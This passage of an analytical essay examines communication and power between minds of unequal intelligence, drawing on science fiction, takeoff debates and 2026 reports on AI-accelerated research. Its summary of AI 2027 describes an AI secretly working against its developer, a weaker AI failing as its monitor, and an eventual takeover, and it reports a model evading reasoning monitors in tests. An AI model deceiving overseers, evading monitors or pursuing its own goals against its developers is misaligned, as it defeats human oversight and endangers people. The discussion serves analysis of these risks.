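These waits are in subjective time. They would be longer in practice, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. Minds running at a thousand times human speed could talk across a city without long waits, but at a million times they would need to be in the same building.

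Crowding would also make it hard to get rid of heat. Suppose every em in a group runs ten times faster and uses ten times as much power. To keep everyone within immediate reach, the group must fit into a tenth of the radius, and so a thousandth of the volume. It would produce 10,000 times as much heat per cubic metre, and the heat would have to escape through a hundredth of the surface area. At some point, the ems would have to run more slowly or keep fewer others within immediate reach.

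The same limits apply inside a single large mind. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Anders Sandberg examined what physics would allow a planet-sized computer to do. A larger computer can have more memory and processing power, but signals take longer to cross it. Light takes nearly half a second to cross Jupiter. If the parts of a Jupiter-sized brain ran at a million times human speed, a message from one side to the other would take more than five subjective days. With delays that long, the parts might make most of their decisions alone, and the brain could become a society of local minds unless it slowed down enough to think as a single mind.

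### Orion's Arm

Brains of this size are common in Orion's Arm, a shared world that volunteers, including Sandberg, began publishing online in 2000. It is set about ten thousand years in the future and grades minds by "toposophic" level, after Golem's word for the study of possible kinds of mind. Ordinary humans and their equals are at level S0. The highest known level is S6, where a single mind may span many star systems.

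Each level differs in kind from the one below, as in Golem's account. A mind at S0 can't understand one at S1 just by working longer, and trying to ascend may destroy it or drive it mad. The strongest minds, called archailects, rule empires in which many humans live comfortably, much as in Banks's Culture. Archailects speak to their subjects through weaker minds or avatars, and provide devices that people can use without understanding them.

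The numbered levels only rank minds, as IQ scores do, and nobody has a test that would separate S3 from S4. Minds also may not come in separate levels at all. Golem admits it does not know why they should, and ability varies smoothly within human populations. If intelligence rose smoothly, the boundaries between levels would be arbitrary, like those between income brackets, rather than natural, like those between species.

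### Rising from one level to another

| World | What passes between levels | Who can rise | Who can force whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Devices go down, while raw materials and art go up | People who move outwards, and civilisations that become Powers | Stronger minds can force weaker ones, but lose ability as they move inwards |
| *Golem XIV* | Lectures go down, while questions and electricity go up | Machines that rebuild themselves and survive | Stronger minds could force weaker ones, but mostly take no interest |
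| *The Age of Em* | Orders and wages go down, while work goes up | Ems that can pay for more speed | Faster ems have the advantage, but law restrains them while they accept it |
| Orion's Arm | Devices and protection go down, while obedience goes up | Minds that survive ascension | Higher minds can force lower ones, and mainly fear rivals of their own level |

In all four worlds, some weaker minds can become strong. The rest might hope that those who rose would remember them and speak for them. This is plausible for an em, who would be the same person at a higher speed, but less so for a mind that had become a different kind of mind. Golem thinks it would have to degrade itself intellectually to become a person.

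Participants in the 1998 debate disagreed about how large such a change would seem. Michael Lorrey argued that people always consider themselves human and that their view of what lies ahead expands as they advance. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see the change this way, but he compared it to the change from a four-cell embryo to a child, who can be called an improved embryo but does not remember being one or take the embryo's side.

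Lorrey expected groups at different levels of intelligence to become incomprehensible to each other, but thought there would always be "niches and reservations and uses" for everyone. The word "reservations" makes this less reassuring, because the peoples who live on reservations today mostly did not choose to move there.

### Messages down a chain

If neighbouring levels understand each other fairly well, a message might pass through the intermediate levels from the highest to the lowest, even if those two could not communicate directly. If each step preserves 95 per cent of the content, about 60 per cent (0.95<sup>10</sup>) is left after ten steps and only 8 per cent after fifty.

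Whether 60 per cent of a message is useful depends on the message. Someone who heard that much of a news report would have a good idea of what had happened, but 60 per cent of a bridge's design isn't enough to build from, and a proof missing a single line can be useless. If a proof arrives complete, though, people at the bottom can check it for themselves, however many minds have handled it.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct. If three neighbours pass on each fact independently, and the listener believes the majority, a step that was 95 per cent accurate becomes 99.3 per cent accurate. Ten such steps would preserve about 93 per cent of the facts. But an interpreter usually leaves out what the listener can't understand, and three interpreters would probably leave out the same things. A dishonest interpreter could also change the message, and the level below couldn't compare it with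 the original.

Adding levels helps only if halving the gap between them more than halves the loss at each step. If a message passes through ten steps that each preserve 95 per cent of it, about 60 per cent survives. Using twenty steps halves each gap. If this also halves the loss per step, to 2.5 per cent, the total surviving is still about 60 per cent. If it cuts the loss per step to a quarter, about 78 per cent survives. Which is more realistic probably depends on whether the difficulty comes from the amount of unfamiliar material or from having to grasp many unfamiliar ideas at once.

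A chain also fails if nothing gets through at one step. Golem stands between Annie and the human race, but it has nothing from Annie to pass on. Ems could pass messages along a chain with little loss, but they would hardly need one. A very fast em can leave a letter for a very slow one, because both think in human concepts.

A stronger mind might also skip the levels in between. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a Power called Old One rebuilds a man, Pham Nuwen, from remains in a wrecked spaceship and uses him as its agent. He can talk to people in their own terms, but at first he is unsure whether his memories are real. People who hear from a Power through such an agent avoid the errors of a long chain of intermediaries, but they lose the chance to check the message with a neighbour one level up, who might understand the Power slightly better.

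### Whether the top level loses interest

The silence of the Powers and of Honest Annie suggests that the strongest minds would stop paying attention to everyone else, who might have nothing new to tell them. Faster minds would lose interest sooner. A mind that could stay interested in its neighbours for fifty subjective years would lose interest after 18 days of human time if it ran at a thousand times human speed, and after 26 minutes at a million times.

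But a fast mind can deal with its neighbours using only part of its attention. Golem gives lectures with a hundredth of itself, and other machines could leave a slow copy behind. Staying in touch would then take so little effort that even a faint interest might be enough. Some biologists spend their lives studying ants, though people have no practical need for most of what they have learned about them.

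The number of strong minds also matters. If each of a thousand Powers independently had a 1 per cent chance of staying interested in the Beyond, at least one almost certainly would. But having many Powers would not make this likelier if they all lost interest for the same reason, for example because every sufficiently intelligent mind found something better to do. In *Golem XIV*, the two machines leave together, but two are too few to show a general rule.

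The stories are weak evidence, since an author who makes a mind silent also avoids having to write what it would say. Lem wanted readers to take Golem's parting from humanity as tongue-in-cheek, and he called the book a magnifying projector for his own views.

Weaker minds might not want the attention of stronger ones. The Blight remains interested in the people of the Beyond because it wants to control them, and the harm done by one such mind could outweigh the good done by many friendly Powers.

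Weaker minds are safe with indifferent stronger ones only if the stronger ones want nothing that the weaker ones need. Golem calculates that a mind of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and that one of the eighteenth would melt the continents. It therefore expects a growing mind to leave its planet. If such a mind kept growing on Earth, people could lose their oceans even if it took no interest in humanity.

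## What an intelligence explosion would do to such societies

In Orion's Arm, people have had about ten thousand years to get used to minds above their own level. In an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, people might have a few years or even a few days. The outcome would depend on speed and on how many minds rise, whether minds at the levels in between survive, and whether people can rise too. These factors can vary separately. For example, one machine could pull ahead of everybody over a century, or a whole species could become brilliant in a week.

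### The debate of 1998

In the mailing-list debate between Finney and colleagues, Vinge distinguished hard takeoffs from soft ones. He later explained that a soft takeoff would last years, and that people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and, like an avalanche, give no obvious warning. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff among huge numbers of small networked devices. The next most likely was no takeoff, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software. He admitted that betting on this was foolish. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed.

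Hanson doubted that faster processors would bring much faster progress. He argued that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, and growth hardly changed. Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to affect growth. Hanson answered that the economy would double perhaps every two years even if computers came to dominate it and kept improving at their current rate, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

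In Yudkowsky's more explosive model, computers as capable as humans take two years to double the speed of computers. Working at the new speed, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and he did not expect twice as many engineers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky agreed that the model was not a plausible forecast. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he thought past human progress was a poor guide once machines could speed progress up.

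Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, some hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. This is a good reason to expect the whole economy to change more slowly than the laboratories, but it does not prevent the shear, because a laboratory can use its own inventions without waiting for anyone else.

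Lorrey thought nobody would ever reach the singularity, because it was only the horizon of a person's view of the future and would recede as they advanced. At best, this is true of people who advance with the technology. Lorrey himself expected anyone too many software generations behind to become obsolete. Vinge agreed that those who advanced would see a horizon, but questioned whether they would still be the same people. Processes in the computer networks of the time already appeared and disappeared readily. If such processes were as capable as people, he thought, the idea of a lasting self might break down, and it would be hard to describe the change as "us" moving on to better things.

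### When feedback sustains itself

Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity because each round takes half as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a particular date only if the time needed to go once round the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose instead that each generation of machines takes six months to build, and that successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Capability then grows about a thousandfold in two years and keeps speeding up without ever becoming infinite, though people living through such growth might not care about the difference.

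Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They consider algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model of a given ability needs less computing to train. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

A 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly increases the flow of new improvements by *a* per cent. It also makes AI systems *b* per cent more capable, and because these systems help with research, each 1 per cent of capability adds *c* per cent to the flow. The total increase is therefore *a* + *bc* per cent. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If the systems become better researchers and *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These figures are illustrative, but *a*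 has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate how close AI is to this point. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, and they estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, reports that the best released models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gains of 9 per cent a point slightly more than triple productivity each year, while gains of 15 per cent would multiply it by about seven.

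Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative and think the effect has been growing. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of them wrote that shortages of data, computing power or experiments might halt an acceleration, but they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

### AI research in 2026

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic claimed its Claude models had written 80 per cent of the code it added to its software. Writing code is only part of research, so this figure does not show how much faster the research went. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup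 and a higher figure described as plausible.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

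Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff claimed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

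Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. News of rapid progress could raise the share price, although the company's earlier public statement had, if anything, understated how fast it was progressing.

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Some of this rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers gave the agents rather than better models. The researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's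 coding assistant.

None of this shows that AI progress can yet sustain its own acceleration. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and stays there has doubled its speed but is no longer accelerating. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, become better at making further changes, but that studies have not yet shown that improvement reliably accelerates. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident.

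### Institutions that adapt too slowly

Suppose the capability of machines, measured by the length of the tasks they can do, doubles every four months, and a parliament needs two years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Capability would double six times in those two years, so a law written for machines that can do an hour's work would take effect when they could do 64 hours' work, or eight working days.

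In general, an institution that takes *L* years to adapt faces a 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>-fold change if capability doubles every *T* years.

| Capability doubles every | Change in six months | Change in two years | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 4 months | 3-fold | 64-fold | 1 billion-fold |

A parliament that responded in one year instead of two would face an 8-fold change instead of a 64-fold one. Parliaments could also write laws that do not depend on what machines can do. A ban on letting any machine control the water supply would go out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous abilities.

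The table treats capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as those needed to improve AI, from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Machines could improve quickly at writing programs but only slowly at running a hospital. A society would then have more time to prepare than people would expect from the test scores, though it might still have to deal with a few companies whose software nobody else understood.

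Companies that use AI already face a small version of this problem. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If machines do nine tenths of a job instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, the job goes only ten times as fast. The company then has a strong incentive to give machines the last tenth too, even if it consists of checking the machines' work.

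### Stories about who rises

In Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), Earth leaves a region of space that has slowed nerve cells for millions of years, and within days people and animals become several times more intelligent. Workers abandon dull jobs, farm animals break out, and cities run short of food. Sheila, a physicist's wife, cannot bear the change and reverses it by damaging her brain with an electric shock. Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, becomes more capable than most people were before the change, and runs the farm with the help of a dog and some chimpanzees. Eventually the most intelligent people leave for the stars, and leave Earth to people like Brock.

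The trouble in Anderson's story comes from the speed of the change, because jobs, farms and marriages that suited the old minds no longer suit the new ones. No small group gains power over everyone else. Differences between people can also grow when everyone becomes more intelligent. If everyone became five times as capable, the ratio between the most and least capable people would stay the same, but the absolute difference would be five times as large. No scale of intelligence shows whether the ratio or the absolute difference matters for conversation.

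Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through a slower change, which Vinge classed as a soft takeoff. Machine minds, some of them descended from automated companies, dismantle the inner planets to build computers. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which is too complicated for human minds. People can join only by altering themselves until they lose most of what makes them human, and the rest flee to the outer solar system.

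Their problem is worse than wages below the cost of living, because they cannot even understand the offers. They have decades to adapt but still lose their place in the economy, because they can keep up only by becoming a different kind of mind. The question Vinge raised against Lorrey becomes practical here, since a person deciding whether to join Economics 2.0 must judge whether the resulting mind will still be the same person.

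A small group of people could also become much more capable than everyone else by using machines that they still control. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures, and in one of them people still direct research, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Such a group's goals would be entirely human, which would make it easier for everyone else to understand but not necessarily easier to resist.

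### Overseers one generation behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff that lasts months. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so the copies experience a year of work every week. People cannot keep up, so the company relies on the less capable Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. Agent-3 cannot understand Agent-4's internal language, just as people cannot understand Agent-3's.

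Agent-3 does catch signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears a Chinese rival, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals rather than the company's. The machines later kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to systems that reason in English, so that people can read their thoughts. The scenario therefore has levels between humans and the strongest mind, but each is the top level for only a few months, and a failure at any one level is enough to break the chain.

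Rapid progress makes oversight weaker at every step. The company has no time to learn how Agent-3 behaves as an overseer before it needs another overseer for Agent-5. Slower progress would let people test Agent-3, compare it with other overseers and replace it if it did badly, though it would not make Agent-3 more intelligent.

The scenario is fiction, but some of its assumptions can be tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also classed it as the first model it had released with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR's estimate is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. One company's test scores are weak evidence for such a comparison, and none of these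 findings shows that a model has hidden goals like Agent-4's.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an intelligence explosion might stop itself. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a more capable system share its creator's goals, whether the creator is a person or an AI. An AI that cared about its goals would therefore have a reason not to build a successor that might abandon them. Agent-4 doesn't face this difficulty because it has found a way to make its successor share its goals. A less capable AI might also build a successor because people told it to, or because it feared that a rival would build one first. The argument is a better reason to expect pauses than to expect every AI to refuse.

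### Losing influence without a jump

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if there is no takeoff and no machine seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI will tend to lose to competitors who do.

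The losses can also reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from companies run by machines depends less on its citizens' willingness to work and pay tax, and the companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. Some states that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they already take little notice of their citizens. Hume's remark that force is on the side of the governed rested on governments' dependence on their citizens.

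One objection is that people often keep their influence after others stop needing their labour. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but vote in large numbers and receive generous benefits. However, pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to grow old and want pensions themselves. Machines would not expect to become human, so humans might lack this protection. The argument then depends on whether laws and voting rights can outlast the need for human labour that supported them.

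A gradual change would give people time to notice the problem and agree on a response, but there might be no event alarming enough to make them do so. In *AI 2027*, the company at least has to decide whether to shut Agent-4 down. In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, each step might look like a sensible way for a business to save money.

### Claims that do not depend on speed

Many difficulties between unequal minds would be the same if the gap took a century to open. People would still take in speech at about 39 bits a second. An adviser whose interests differed from theirs would still have a reason to be vague. Whether wages covered food and shelter would depend on how capable and cheap machines had become, not how quickly they had improved, though slow growth would give people more time to buy land or shares first. Passengers on a ship that could override them at will would be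 dominated in Pettit's sense even if their ancestors had boarded it willingly over centuries.

Some protections would also survive fast growth. A program like Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so people wouldn't have to replace it each time a stronger mind appears. The test with the two graphs works against a prover of any strength, as long as the coin stays secret.

Other protections take time to work. People can come to trust an adviser by watching what it does when it would gain by lying, but if a new version replaces it every few months, they have to judge each version by its predecessor's record. Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace through contracts works best while machines and humans can still hurt each other, and a fast takeoff might end that stage before any court had heard a case. Terms learned in layers are useful only if the stronger mind still uses them when the pupil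 has learned the last layer. In Chiang's story, human scientists have just confirmed one interpretation of some ten-year-old metahuman papers. If capability doubled every four months, the minds that wrote those papers would by then be about a billionth as capable as the latest ones.
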